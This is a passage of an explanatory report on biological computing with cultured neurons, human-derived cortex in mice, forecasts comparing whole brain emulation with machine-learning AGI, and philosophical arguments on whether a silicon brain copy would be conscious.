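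Cole reports that the system learned nothing when he replaced the cells' spikes with zeros or random numbers, and concludes that the cells do the learning. These tests show that information about the game has to pass through the cells, but not that the cells change. If a plain wire connected the encoder to the decoder, cutting it would also stop the learning.

Cole also reports that the score kept rising after he froze the encoder. This is better evidence, but the decoder's weights are adjustable by default, and he does not say whether he froze those too. A decisive test would freeze both networks and compare the living culture with one whose synapses could not change. Cole gives no figures for any of the tests, and the guide to them on Mintlify, a software documentation site, lists only the results users should expect.

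Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, suspects that the software is learning to work around the neurons. He quotes Cole's remark that the decoder tends to become a "policy head", meaning that it starts choosing the actions itself. But in Cole's notes, the remark is about an optional, more powerful decoder, not the simple one in the video. The quotation is therefore poor evidence for Buntz's suspicion, though the suspicion may still be right.

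Clubic's *À Singapour, ce data center utilise des neurones humains* reports that Doom took Cole less than a week, while Pong took 18 months. DishBrain's cultures improved at Pong within 20 minutes, so the 18 months presumably refers to developing the system. The comparison does not show that neurons now learn faster.

### Better-controlled tasks in 2026

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, gave 26 cultures a much simpler task. A simulated animal searched for food on a six-by-six grid. The cells received one signal when the smell of food was strongest ahead, a second when it was strongest to the left, and a third when it was strongest to the right or behind. They could move the animal forwards or turn it.

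Over 4,000 hours, the researchers tried 1,296 ways of delivering the signals. They retested the best 64 four times each and selected 12 that consistently produced learning. Choosing the best of so many settings can make chance results look like learning, though the repeated tests reduce this risk. The researchers kept the encoder and decoder fixed during each learning phase, so any improvement within a phase came from the cells.

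The preprint also reports that the 12 settings significantly outperformed deep Q-networks, artificial neural networks that learn by trial and error, over the same number of steps. Each trial allowed at most 150 steps, and deep Q-networks usually need many more. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a task that modern software agents can do well. Even a three-line program could find the food by turning towards the smell and then moving forwards.

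A group at Dresden University of Technology tested a CL1 independently in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026). The group shrank images of handwritten zeros and ones to 16 pixels each and turned the pixels into pulses. They trained a decoder to recognise the digit from the cells' responses, then held the decoder fixed and began giving the cells feedback.

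In the best session, accuracy rose from 91.9% before feedback to 95.6% with it, so the cells' learning from feedback can account for at most 3.7 percentage points. The three other ways of encoding the pixels did worse after feedback began, although the group tested them in far fewer sessions. With four digits, the best method reached only 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. All the results come from a single culture.

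*Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* also reports goal-directed learning in cortical organoids on Cartpole, a standard test in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports that organoids helped a computer recognise Braille, but the experiment did not directly test whether the tissue could learn.

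| Task | Evidence | What conventional software learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pong (DishBrain) | Peer-reviewed paper | Nothing during play |
| Recognising speakers (Brainoware) | Peer-reviewed paper | How to interpret the organoid's activity |
| Doom (CL1) | Company video and developer's notes | Which pulses to send and how to interpret the spikes |
| Finding food on a grid (CL1) | Preprint from the manufacturer and Honda | Which pulse settings work best, before the final tests |
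| Telling zeros from ones (CL1) | Preprint from a university | How to interpret the spikes, before feedback began |

### The Singapore data centre

Despite these modest results, Cortical Labs already rents out its machines. On 16 July 2026, the company and DayOne, a data centre operator, started up 20 CL1s at the National University of Singapore, according to *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore’s newest data centre needs to be fed* in The Straits Times. Technicians feed the cells every three days. Cortical Labs runs another 120 units in Melbourne, where about 20 customers pay $2,200 a month per unit, and it hopes to install up to 1,000 in Singapore.

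Cortical Labs advertises that its neurons need little energy or training data "to master complex tasks", but none of the published results shows them mastering one. The company's chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, told The Straits Times that the neurons would suit humanoid robots and cybersecurity, where data are scarce, but conceded that silicon is far better for the fast, precise calculations that language models need.

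The claim about energy is also hard to assess. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons*, gives the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit. The Straits Times reports 30 watts, including life support, while Clubic reports 850 to 1,000 watts. Clubic's figure may be for a whole rack, since about 30 units at 30 watts each would use 900 watts. The Straits Times compares the CL1 with a leading AI chip, which can use 700 watts, but the chip does far more calculation. A fair comparison would measure the energy each needs for the same task, and Clubic notes that Cortical Labs has not published such a figure.

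### What limits the tissue

The cultures on these chips have more neurons than a fruit fly's brain but can do far less than a fly, and they struggle to tell even four digits apart. The number of neurons matters less than how the neurons connect to each other and to a body.

Organoids grown in a dish are difficult to enlarge because they have no working blood supply. Oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse in from the surface, so cells in the middle of a large organoid tend to die. This limits most organoids to a few millimetres across. They also lack the senses and other brain regions that shape a developing cortex.

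No two cultures are quite the same, and each one changes over time. In DishBrain, cultures whose activity was too uneven across the chip played no better than the controls. Schottlender and colleagues found that activity in their culture later became concentrated in one area, which lowered its accuracy even after they had optimised the electrodes. A company can copy a trained artificial network exactly, but nobody can transfer what one culture has learned to another.

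The cells in a CL1 survive for up to six months, though researchers reported in 2026 that they had kept brain organoids alive for five years. Cells that survive do not necessarily retain what they have learned, and DishBrain's cultures did not reliably improve from one day to the next.

### Mice with human-derived cortex

An animal's body can provide blood, nutrients and signals that a dish lacks. In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where they grew larger and became more active than in a dish. But Pașca explained in Live Science's *Scientists shrank mice's brains and replaced the missing tissue with human 'organoids'* that the human cells developed about 20 times more slowly than the rats' own and lost the competition for space.

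His team reported a way around this in *Nature* in September 2026. They engineered mice that never develop most of their cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory. As adults, these mice have 2% of the normal amount of cortical tissue and a large fluid-filled cavity where the rest would be, according to Qubit's *Emberi agyszövettel élő egereket hoztak létre a Stanford kutatói* (2026). The researchers placed four human organoids in the cavity of each two-day-old mouse.

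Three months later, human-derived tissue made up 91.9% of the combined cortical volume in seven mice, as EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* reports. The human neurons were active together, connected to the mouse's nervous system, and sent axons as far as the spinal cord in the neck. They included von Economo neurons, a rare type that nobody had grown before, according to International Business Times' *Stanford Scientists Create 'Xenocortical' Mice With Human Brain Tissue*.

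The 91.9% figure refers only to the cortex, and the mouse's own cortex was almost entirely missing. If the remaining mouse tissue was still about 2% of a normal cortex, the human tissue had less than a quarter of the volume of a normal mouse cortex. This is a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different groups of mice.

The researchers also tested the animals' memory in a maze. Mice without a cortex could not remember which arms they had already visited, while mice with human tissue did better than chance. Qubit concludes that the human tissue contributed to the animals' thinking. EconoTimes takes the safer view that the maze results do not establish what the human neurons did.

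Showing that one group beat chance and another did not is weaker evidence than showing a direct difference between the two groups. Even if the transplant did improve memory, it might have done so by filling the cavity or by releasing chemicals that helped the surviving mouse neurons. Researchers could test this by temporarily silencing the human neurons while the mouse is in the maze. If its memory then failed, the activity of those neurons was probably responsible for the improvement.

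Another experiment gives some evidence that the human tissue affects behaviour. Five hours of low oxygen badly damaged the tissue, and the mice then walked and balanced less well. The same treatment had no visible effect on ordinary mice. But mice with no cortex walk almost normally, so the damaged tissue may have disturbed the rest of the brain rather than stopped doing something the animal needed.

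Nothing in the results suggests that the mice gained human abilities. Pașca told International Business Times that the transplants "are not miniature brains", and he considers repeating the experiment in a primate clearly unacceptable.

### Grown, not copied

The neurons form their own connections in both the dishes and the mice. Kagan and colleagues note that the cells in DishBrain were randomly positioned relative to the areas that controlled the paddle, so they had to organise themselves around the task. Even an organoid grown from a particular person's skin shares only that person's genes, not the wiring their brain acquired through experience, so it has none of their memories.

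No known method can reproduce a mapped connectome in living cells. Copying even the fruit fly's brain would mean placing every neuron, guiding its axon to the right partners, and setting the strength of each synapse. Biologists can choose roughly which cell types an organoid contains and fuse organoids that resemble different brain regions. Electrodes can strengthen or weaken connections, but each one affects many cells at once. Even if someone built the copy, plasticity would start to change its connections as soon as the cells became active.

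Growing neurons is a different route from emulation, and Chalmers's argument for emulation does not apply to it. A grown network starts without a working brain's organisation, so researchers would have to discover how to shape and train it. This is much like the software problem that emulation was supposed to avoid, and researchers would also have to keep the neurons alive.

Supporters' one strong reply is that every human brain is also grown rather than copied. Genes, a body and experience are enough to produce general intelligence in a child. But a developing brain receives signals that no laboratory can yet reproduce. "We simply don't know what to add in," Pașca told Live Science. A child's brain also spends years controlling a body and learning from other people, while a culture on a CL1 receives a few dozen streams of pulses.

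### What researchers still hope for

Kagan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a general form of biological intelligence could, in theory, arrive before AGI because living neurons are so efficient. Schottlender and colleagues cite an estimate that the human brain matches a supercomputer's computing power with about a millionth of the energy. That is a good reason to study neurons, but a culture of the same cells would have to do work comparable to the brain's before it could be considered as efficient.

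In the nearer term, Zhou and colleagues want to combine living cells with silicon, perhaps to control robots that must adapt quickly. Schottlender and colleagues suggest connecting several specialised cultures or organoids, since a single culture performed poorly with more than two digits. A reasonable next test would be whether a culture can learn a second task without forgetting the first, and still do both a week later with the software unchanged.

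The medical uses are closer, and they don't require the tissue to be intelligent. Researchers can grow neurons from patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia or severe autism and watch how they develop. They can also test whether a drug changes how a culture learns. Pașca's team built its mice for this kind of research, particularly on brain injuries around birth.

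## Whether emulation could reach general intelligence before machine learning does

Machine learning will probably reach general intelligence before anyone emulates a human brain. Most forecasts put general intelligence between the late 2020s and the 2040s, while even optimistic forecasts put human brain emulation in the 2040s or later. The ranges overlap a little, and the size of the overlap depends on how forecasters define general intelligence.

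### The two sets of dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of when AGI could arrive. It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years.

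AI researchers gave later dates in a large 2023 survey. Their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question about the same kind of AI can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

AGI forecasts of every type have moved earlier. The survey's 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before. Nobody can yet check how accurate the forecasters are, so the shared direction is more informative than any single date. AI models also often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years. By early 2026, three language models could draft most of RAND's review, which its researchers then checked and revised.

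Emulations of small animals may also be fairly near. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of a project on that scale in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates, on optimistic assumptions, that if one succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimates that if human emulation ever arrives, there is an even chance it will do so by 2064.

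| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI company leaders | AGI, on varying definitions | 2027 to 2030 |
| Prediction markets and computing trends | AGI, on varying definitions | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |
| Schons, 2025 | First human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
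| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 (median) |

The survey's 2047 date is the median estimate of researchers asked in 2023, while Schons's date of the late 2040s assumes that things go well. The first human emulation he forecasts might also have fixed connections and so fall short of general intelligence. Emulation could still come first if machine learning stalled for decades, or if emulation research received far more money and went unusually well.

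### Where the 2064 estimate comes from

The 2064 date is easy to confuse with the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote, but the roadmap gives dates only for computer hardware. Sandberg obtained the later figure by simulating 100,000 possible futures. For each one, his program randomly chose the level of detail an emulation would need (usually close to level 5, which includes ion channels), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. It also assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and typically take about a decade. For the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a model, it allowed a much wider range of times. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

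T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

In 20% of the futures, computers never become powerful enough for human emulation. Among the futures in which emulation arrives, a quarter have it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Across all the futures, about 40% have it by 2064.

An earlier version of the model, based on older computing data, gave a median of 2059, but in 51% of its simulated futures the hardware was never good enough. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the model's assumption that the price of computing would soon stop falling.

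Sandberg says that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Attempts to emulate the roundworm suggest giving neuroscience more weight, since computers are already powerful enough to run a worm's nervous system but modellers still lack the measurements. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists tiny probes for collecting neural data as one of the two greatest uncertainties, and such probes remain speculative. However, the model does not allow for AI accelerating the research, so its dates could be too late.

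### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong forum user djbinder, compares the two routes in detail. It divides emulation into two problems. Scanning means finding out how the neurons in a particular brain connect and how strongly. "Functionalization" means learning the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time.

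The memo estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. This is based on 20 microscopes scanning a mouse brain in four years, which djbinder describes as if it had already happened, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution. Schons gives a similar figure, 20 microscopes for about five years, from a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of what the work would require.

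Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. Imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years at the speed of LICONN, a method used to trace neurons in expanded mouse cortex. ExA-SPIM is 56 times faster, which would reduce the time to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion. But its images are too coarse, so the $4 billion estimate depends on an equally fast instrument with finer resolution, which nobody has built.

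djbinder thinks researchers can probably model how a neuron responds over milliseconds or seconds, because the basic equations are well established. Changes over hours and days are much harder to model, because they seem to depend on molecular details and researchers can't watch a synapse change at high resolution in an intact brain. A copy with slightly wrong rules for these slower changes might talk sensibly at first and then drift away from the original's personality, as a person might after long-term drug use.

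One way to learn the rules is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and measure the molecules inside them. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Most differences between people are probably in their wiring rather than in these rules, so researchers might have to do most of this work only once.

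### What AI can speed up

AI can help most with data processing. The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. If AI did all the proofreading at negligible cost, the total would fall by more than 95%, but imaging would still take about five years.

The saving for a human brain would be even larger. Reviewers of the human cortex sample spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours.

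Modellers already use machine learning to estimate neuron properties that they can't measure, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. More capable AI could also choose the most informative experiments to run, or replace some experiments with simulations. Simulating the molecules at a synapse currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment, but AI might find much more efficient methods.

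The physical steps are harder to shorten. Preparing the tissue chemically takes at least several weeks, however many microscopes are available. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. If a team discovered after a scan that it had missed an important molecule, it would have to start again with another brain. Teams would probably test the whole process on mice first to reduce this risk. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

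djbinder estimates how long these steps would take if AGI already existed and quickly became far more capable than human scientists:

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Learning the neurons' rules | 3 to 12 |
| Testing the process on mice | 2 to 4 |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo is not entirely consistent about this, since it calls six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic, but its summary says "several years". All of these figures assume that the work goes fairly smoothly and that someone spends around $10 billion. AI is unlikely to help emulation reach general intelligence first, because AI powerful enough to shorten the work from decades to a year or two would probably be AGI already.

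### The cost of a copied worker

A human brain emulation would also be expensive to run. djbinder estimates that it would need about 20,000 H100s, AI chips released in 2022, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 a senior professional might charge. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

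These are 2026 prices for a technology that may be decades away. A 200-fold fall in the price of computing would make emulations as cheap as human workers, but it would make AI models cheaper too, so the comparison with AI is more convincing than the one with wages. Engineers can redesign an AI model for a particular job, whereas a faithful emulation has to keep the parts of the brain that the job doesn't need. Compressing an emulation into a smaller neural network might make it much cheaper to run, but might not preserve how the person's thinking develops over months or years.

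The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI at intellectual work and would matter only where someone specifically needs a human. Its detailed cost estimates warrant some caution because Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices that contain them. Commenters did little to test the numbers. One agreed with the conclusion and advised djbinder to explain how much of the text was AI-written.

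### Brain-inspired AI before a faithful copy

Emulation research could contribute to AGI even if nobody completes an emulation. The Allen Institute counts this as a benefit and hopes that AI based on the brain would be more accurate, learn more efficiently and use less energy.

A LessWrong post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, treats the same possibility as a danger. Its author expects researchers to understand some parts of the brain long before others. Before they could copy a whole brain, they would produce "partial brain emulations", which could be working models of one brain region or just an accurate account of how neurons learn. AI companies are good at turning such ideas into products and would not need the rest of the brain. They could therefore build a powerful system with some of the brain's abilities but without a human's values.

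The author doubts that a project could avoid this through secrecy, because the work is too large and difficult for an isolated team. Researchers could instead leave out the slow processes behind learning and copy only the brain's fast electrical activity. But that emulation might behave like a person for only about 30 seconds, and the author thinks it would be no more useful than a language model.

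There is little evidence so far that neuroscience does much to speed up AI. Of the major advances in deep learning that djbinder's memo lists, only two drew heavily on neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, a design for processing images. The memo attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

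The post's author accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience, but attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. This is compatible with djbinder's estimate. A small project that maps more wiring would probably make little difference to AI, but getting close to a working human emulation would require understanding how the brain learns, which could be very valuable to AI developers. If machine learning reaches AGI decades earlier, as the forecasts suggest, developers may no longer need that knowledge.

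### A copied person as a source of human values

The main safety argument for emulation is that a copied person would already have human values, whereas developers have to train values into an AI model and may fail. Supporters hope to copy trustworthy people and have the copies supervise AI or do safety research. A more ambitious idea is to make a copied person gradually more intelligent, so that the first superhuman system starts out as a human being. Some supporters want to move quickly, and the online dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* examines one such plan, with Sandberg among the participants.

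Timing is the biggest weakness of this argument. If AGI arrives first, its developers will have made the important early decisions before there is a copied person to consult. djbinder adds that language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and that researchers can study living people without the destructive scan that would kill them. A copy could also have subtle faults that leave it "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might become untrustworthy in such strange circumstances.

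Machine learning could weaken the argument further. If modellers train a network to fill in the parts of a brain they couldn't measure, the copy may perform well without working as a human does. The more of the copy they make this way, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values.

For these reasons, djbinder thinks emulation could help mainly if governments agreed to pause AI development for long enough to build one. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner then makes the difference with a probability of about

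hΔe^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months of a 12-month project, which gives at most 0.9%. It uses 0.3% as a more typical value. It multiplies this by a 1% chance that emulations are useful and the pause happens, and by an assumed 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe. The result is that the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. Every factor is a rough guess, and raising two of them tenfold would increase the benefit a hundredfold.

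A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a project to create a true human emulation would be harmful, but is enthusiastic about mapping the wiring of small groups of neurons, separate from the cortex, that produce innate drives such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. These maps could help researchers work out how to give an AI system similar drives. The cortex does most of the learning, but the maps would probably reveal little new about how it learns, since thousands of smaller studies have already examined its circuits.

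The post's author replies that the argument mainly concerns projects aiming for a complete human emulation, and is unsure whether mapping alone would speed up AI. Their underlying disagreement is about how much risk of hastening AGI to accept in return for progress on making it safe.

### A fast copy that can change itself

The post's author thinks a true human emulation would be very useful. Such a person might think much faster than everyone else and rewrite parts of their own mind, and could use these abilities to protect humanity from unsafe AGI. But they would also be very powerful and cut off from ordinary human life. Power might corrupt them, or they might accidentally damage their own values while trying to become more intelligent. The author would accept these risks, with safeguards, because the risk from AGI seems greater.

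How much power emulations would have depends partly on when they arrive. The memo forecasts AI computing capacity equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that could run about 20 emulations, at no more than five times human speed. They would be a small group of expensive workers rather than a sudden takeover. But in 43% of Sandberg's simulated futures, computers are ready before the scanning or the neuroscience, and in some of these futures, $1 million could run billions of copies.

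Self-modification could be dangerous even at normal speed. Small chemical changes can alter a person's personality, and making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. djbinder expects the effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI system when engineers control its design. An emulated person could test each change on a copy first and keep an earlier version to return to. But a short test might miss a change in values that took years to appear, and a modified person might no longer want to go back.

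## A brain copied in silicon: whether it would be conscious

Suppose that, decades from now, a laboratory scans the brain of a piano teacher called Nora after her death and runs an emulation of it on an ordinary digital computer. The emulation controls a robot body. It recognises her friends, corrects her pupils' fingering as she would have, and complains of a headache after a noisy lesson. Its internal states also follow one another as hers did, in every detail that affects behaviour. Nobody can build such a copy today, but imagining one lets us take its abilities as given and ask whether it experiences anything.

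The copy would clearly be intelligent by the behavioural measure that Chalmers uses in his emulation argument. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does. A system is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Nora's copy would hold its head and ask for quiet as if it had a headache, but it might not feel the pain that Nora feels when she has one.

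Functionalists expect a silicon copy of a brain to be conscious, because they hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Biological naturalists expect it not to be, because they hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not have.

### Replacing the neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument that such a copy would be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) He argues that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a level fine enough to determine behaviour, have the same experiences. He specifies a system's functional organisation by its parts, each part's possible states, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. This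 specification is close to the roadmap's strict definition of emulation.

He starts by assuming the opposite, that a silicon duplicate of Nora would feel nothing. He then imagines that surgeons had operated on Nora while she was alive. They replace one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same signals in response. Then they replace its neighbour and connect the two chips digitally. They continue until no neurons remain. Nora behaves normally throughout, because each chip affects the rest of her brain exactly as the neuron did. She was conscious at the start and, by assumption, is not at the end, so her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.

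If Nora's visual experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip could switch off everything she saw, and swapping the neuron back would restore it. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this. Any threshold, such as half the neurons or a quarter, would also be arbitrary, and a few molecules inside the decisive neuron would determine whether she saw anything.

If her experience faded, Nora would at some stage see pale pink instead of bright red and feel a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. She would still call the red vivid and ask for a painkiller, and she would believe what she said, at least if beliefs depend on how the brain functions. She would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything she was experiencing. When people fall asleep, their experience fades too, but so do their abilities. Some blind people insist that they can see,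 but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Nora's.

John Searle suggested that someone in Nora's position might realize she was going blind, try to say so, and hear her own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that this horrified Nora would need new beliefs, and nothing in her head could hold them, because her remaining neurons are doing what they did before and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

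Chalmers concludes that her experience most likely stays the same, which contradicts the assumption that the duplicate feels nothing. He offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

Chalmers varies the thought experiment to argue that the duplicate's experiences would also be of the same kind as Nora's. Suppose the duplicate sees blue where Nora sees red. If surgeons replaced her brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue. The surgeons could install the chips for that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two. Each time they flipped it, the apple in front of Nora would look a different colour to her, yet she would notice nothing, because her brain is organised the same way in both positions. He finds this even harder to believe than fading.

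### From a head full of chips to a program

Replacing Nora's neurons with chips does not make her an emulation. Each chip is a separate object in a neuron's place, whereas in a computer a few processors update stored records of billions of neurons. Chalmers extends his argument to the computer by imagining that a tiny person who follows the same rules replaces each chip. One person then takes over the work of two, keeping written notes on the state of each neuron, and this continues until a single person does everything. If the pattern of causes and effects survives among the notes, Chalmers thinks the experience survives too, so the system feels Nora's headache even though the remaining worker does not.

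This step is more doubtful than the replacement of neurons because it is less clear what counts as a part. Seth reports the philosopher Derek Shiller's worry that a bucket of water might briefly match the organisation of a brain if divided into parts in the right way. Functionalists need to say which parts are genuine to avoid calling the bucket conscious. Shiller suggests, among other conditions, that a part must play its role through its own causal powers. Nora's copy has a much better claim than the bucket because it would also have responded correctly if asked different questions, but its stored numbers do not act on each other as neurons do.

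### Whether the replacement parts could exist

Chalmers assumes that a chip could affect its surroundings in every way a neuron does. According to Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2016 that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing all influence neural activity. A partly silicon brain would therefore work differently inside and eventually behave differently, and there would be no reason to expect its experience to stay the same.

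Seth also describes a 2022 argument by Rosa Cao about multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can produce the same mental state. She argues that evolution has made the brain's functions depend so closely on its chemistry that silicon probably cannot perform them. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so replacement chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a neuron's signalling is partly self-maintenance.

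Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. He says that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has Nora's organisation, and his principle does not apply to silicon. This protects the principle but makes it less useful to supporters of emulation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells are conscious, because the laws of nature might allow nothing else to have the right organisation.

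The objection is weaker against Nora's copy than against chips in living tissue. A chip would have to sense real nitric oxide, while an emulation only has to calculate how much there is at each point. That might take an enormous amount of computation, but if modellers managed it well enough for the copy to behave as Nora did, Godfrey-Smith could no longer point to a difference in behaviour. Critics could still deny that a half-replaced brain is possible, which matters because Chalmers's case depends on what Nora would experience at that stage. Chalmers thinks technical obstacles, such as a lack of room for the chips, are irrelevant, but the obstacles Cao describes may be more than technical.

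Seth also reports Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the brain's material, replacing the material would change the experience, and Nora might not notice. People do miss surprisingly large changes in what they see, but usually because they are attending to something else, whereas Nora could stare at the apple while the surgeons flipped the switch.

Mogensen proposes a different way to resist the argument. It assumes that the neural activity behind consciousness has a holistic structure, and so matters as a whole. He considers this assumption the greatest weakness of his response.

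### A simulated storm

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists into two camps in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). Some think computers will never have certain abilities that consciousness requires. Others think a computer could have all these abilities and still feel nothing, because it would lack the right small-scale processes. Schwitzgebel suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as belonging to the first camp and Searle to the second. Nora's copy has all her abilities by assumption, so only the second camp has a reason to deny that it is conscious.

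In 1980 Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and he thought that a simulated mind would not be a mind either. Seth makes the same comparison. Both use "simulation" for any model that runs on a computer, so the term covers Nora's emulation. In Searle's view, conscious states are real higher-level properties of the brain's biology, and a program does not have those properties just because it describes the biology.

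Functionalists reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* on LessWrong, one contributor observes that a simulated calculator really adds numbers and that people can really play games on an emulated Atari console. Seth accepts that simulating a computation produces a computation. The storm example therefore shows only that a model need not have every property of what it models. It does not show whether a simulated brain would lack pain, as a simulated storm lacks wetness, or feel it, as a simulated calculator really adds.

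Some functionalists say that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth replies that this assumes simulated people can feel, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but assuming that they cannot would be just as circular.

Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof is on those who would deny consciousness to a system like Nora's copy. The copy can learn, cooperate, talk about itself and give up small rewards for larger ones as well as she could. If the copy feels nothing, consciousness makes no difference to any of the abilities people normally associate with it. He also argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with many different chemistries, and that it would be odd if only those like us were conscious. This point has little force against Seth, because the aliens would presumably be alive.

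### Metabolism and self-maintenance

Seth's own argument starts from predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain compares the signals it expects with those it receives, and reduces the difference by changing its guess or by acting. Seth extends this to signals from inside the body, which the brain uses mainly to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad in a way that seeing a chair does not.

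He then argues that this regulation extends down to single cells. Each neuron constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, a process called autopoiesis. A computer, like a car factory, does not produce itself.

To connect a cell's survival with the brain's predictions, Seth uses the free energy principle, the same theory on which Kagan and colleagues based the feedback in DishBrain. For a system that receives a sensory signal s, free energy can be written as

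F = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability of the signal according to the system's model of the world, and D measures how far the system's current guess about the signal's causes is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so F is at least as large as the first term, which measures surprise. A signal with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. A living thing has to avoid drifting into disorder. It cannot measure its disorder directly, but it can keep F low, and over time this keeps it in the states it needs for survival.

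Seth suggests that reducing F in perception and using energy to stay alive may be, in some physical sense, the same process. If so, Nora's experiences were inseparable from the processes that kept her cells alive. Her copy might include a detailed model of those processes, but the computer would not need them to keep running. If the modelled cells ran out of glucose, the copy would say it felt faint, but the chips would work normally.

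In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a commentary on Seth's article, Godfrey-Smith (2025) agrees that consciousness is biological but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation. In his view, animals act to get things done, and prediction serves action. A male funnel-web spider can live in his den for years with few surprises, but he has to leave it and face an unpredictable world to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never receive any signal of whether they chose the right moment. If Godfrey-Smith is right, Seth's argument loses the link between metabolism and perception that was meant to explain why being alive matters to experience.

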